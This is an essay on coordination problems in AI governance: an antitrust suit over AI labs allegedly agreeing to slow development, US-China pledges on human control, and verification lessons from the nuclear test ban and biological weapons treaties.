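An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is good. On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cite the leaders' public support for Amodei's essay and the employees' statement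 in July. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that each company may slow down by itself and do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

The court has to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. If they do, earlier cases make it risky to defend it by arguing that it protects the public. An American engineering society once forbade its members to compete on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. In 1986 it ruled against dentists in Indiana who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists said that insurers might deny necessary treatment if they judged from X-rays alone, which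 is close to arguing that a professional's judgement should remain part of the decision.

Two banks that agreed to keep their loan officers would face the same difficulty. Both would have higher costs and slower loans, and a borrower who wanted a loan in a minute could accuse them of conspiring to withhold it. Courts also have good reason to be suspicious, because banks that can agree on loan officers, whether directly or through AI delegates, can also agree on interest rates.

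Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their talks. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, put the question to antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the companies may discuss.

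Competitors have two safer options in the United States. They can jointly ask the government for a law, which is one reason Amodei's November proposals are easier to defend than a private pact. A law would also bind companies that refused to join. Competitors can also bargain together with a union, because American law largely exempts collective bargaining from antitrust rules. The Hollywood studios agreed to limits on AI this way. A union of loan officers could in principle win the same promise from every bank, a promise the banks could not safely make to one another.

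### What governments have said about human control

States have no higher court to enforce their agreements, so they depend more than firms on being able to check each other's compliance and punish violations. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit their use of AI, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. They conclude that such limits depend on international coordination.

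Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

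A shared phrase settles very little without an agreed text. A person who approves a list of a thousand targets is involved in the decision, and so is a person who examines each one for an hour. An earlier, narrower statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is one of the few commitments between rival powers to keep people in control of a particular decision. It was also easy to make, since neither side gains much from launching nuclear weapons a few minutes faster, and it includes no way to check compliance.

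The two governments have done more about accidents. Amodei wrote in a November essay that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack, but it does not show either side how the other makes decisions.

Britain wants a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact is still a plan, and the G20 usually issues declarations that no court can enforce. But it could give governments a common definition of human control, which they would need for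 a stricter agreement.

The longest negotiations concern autonomous weapons. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement before a review conference in November 2026. Many of their governments favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and requiring human control over the rest. But the group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In a United Nations committee vote in November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution calling for progress on the issue. The five that voted against included the United States and Russia, two of the states whose agreement would matter most.

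### An arms agreement that held and one that failed

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None has tested one there since. In 1972 the same three governments sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke it almost at once and built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

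Both treaties had the same parties, and each party had reasons to want the others bound. The treaties differed most in how easily the parties could detect a breach. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect within days or weeks. The negotiators could not agree on the inspections that a ban on underground tests would need, so they left those tests out and banned only what the parties could check from outside. This also made the treaty easier to obey, because the parties could continue to develop weapons through underground tests.

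The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines, and Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the Soviet weapons programme in 1992, about 20 years after the treaty was signed. In the banks' game, a 20-year delay in noticing a breach would raise the weight needed from 0.5 to about 0.97.

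An agreement to keep people in military decisions would be closer to the convention on biological weapons than to the test ban. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner can change one into the other with a software update. The advantage of cheating might also be large in a war. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and did before every attack, and the state would give other parties a short code computed from the record, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a disputed attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code.

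Such records would show when someone approved an attack, but not whether that person had thought about it. Banks could keep similar records of loan approvals, and would have fewer secrets to protect than an army. An agreement between banks to spend a minimum time on each application would therefore be easier to check than an agreement between states. However, the banks would need a regulator's approval or a union contract to make the agreement safely.
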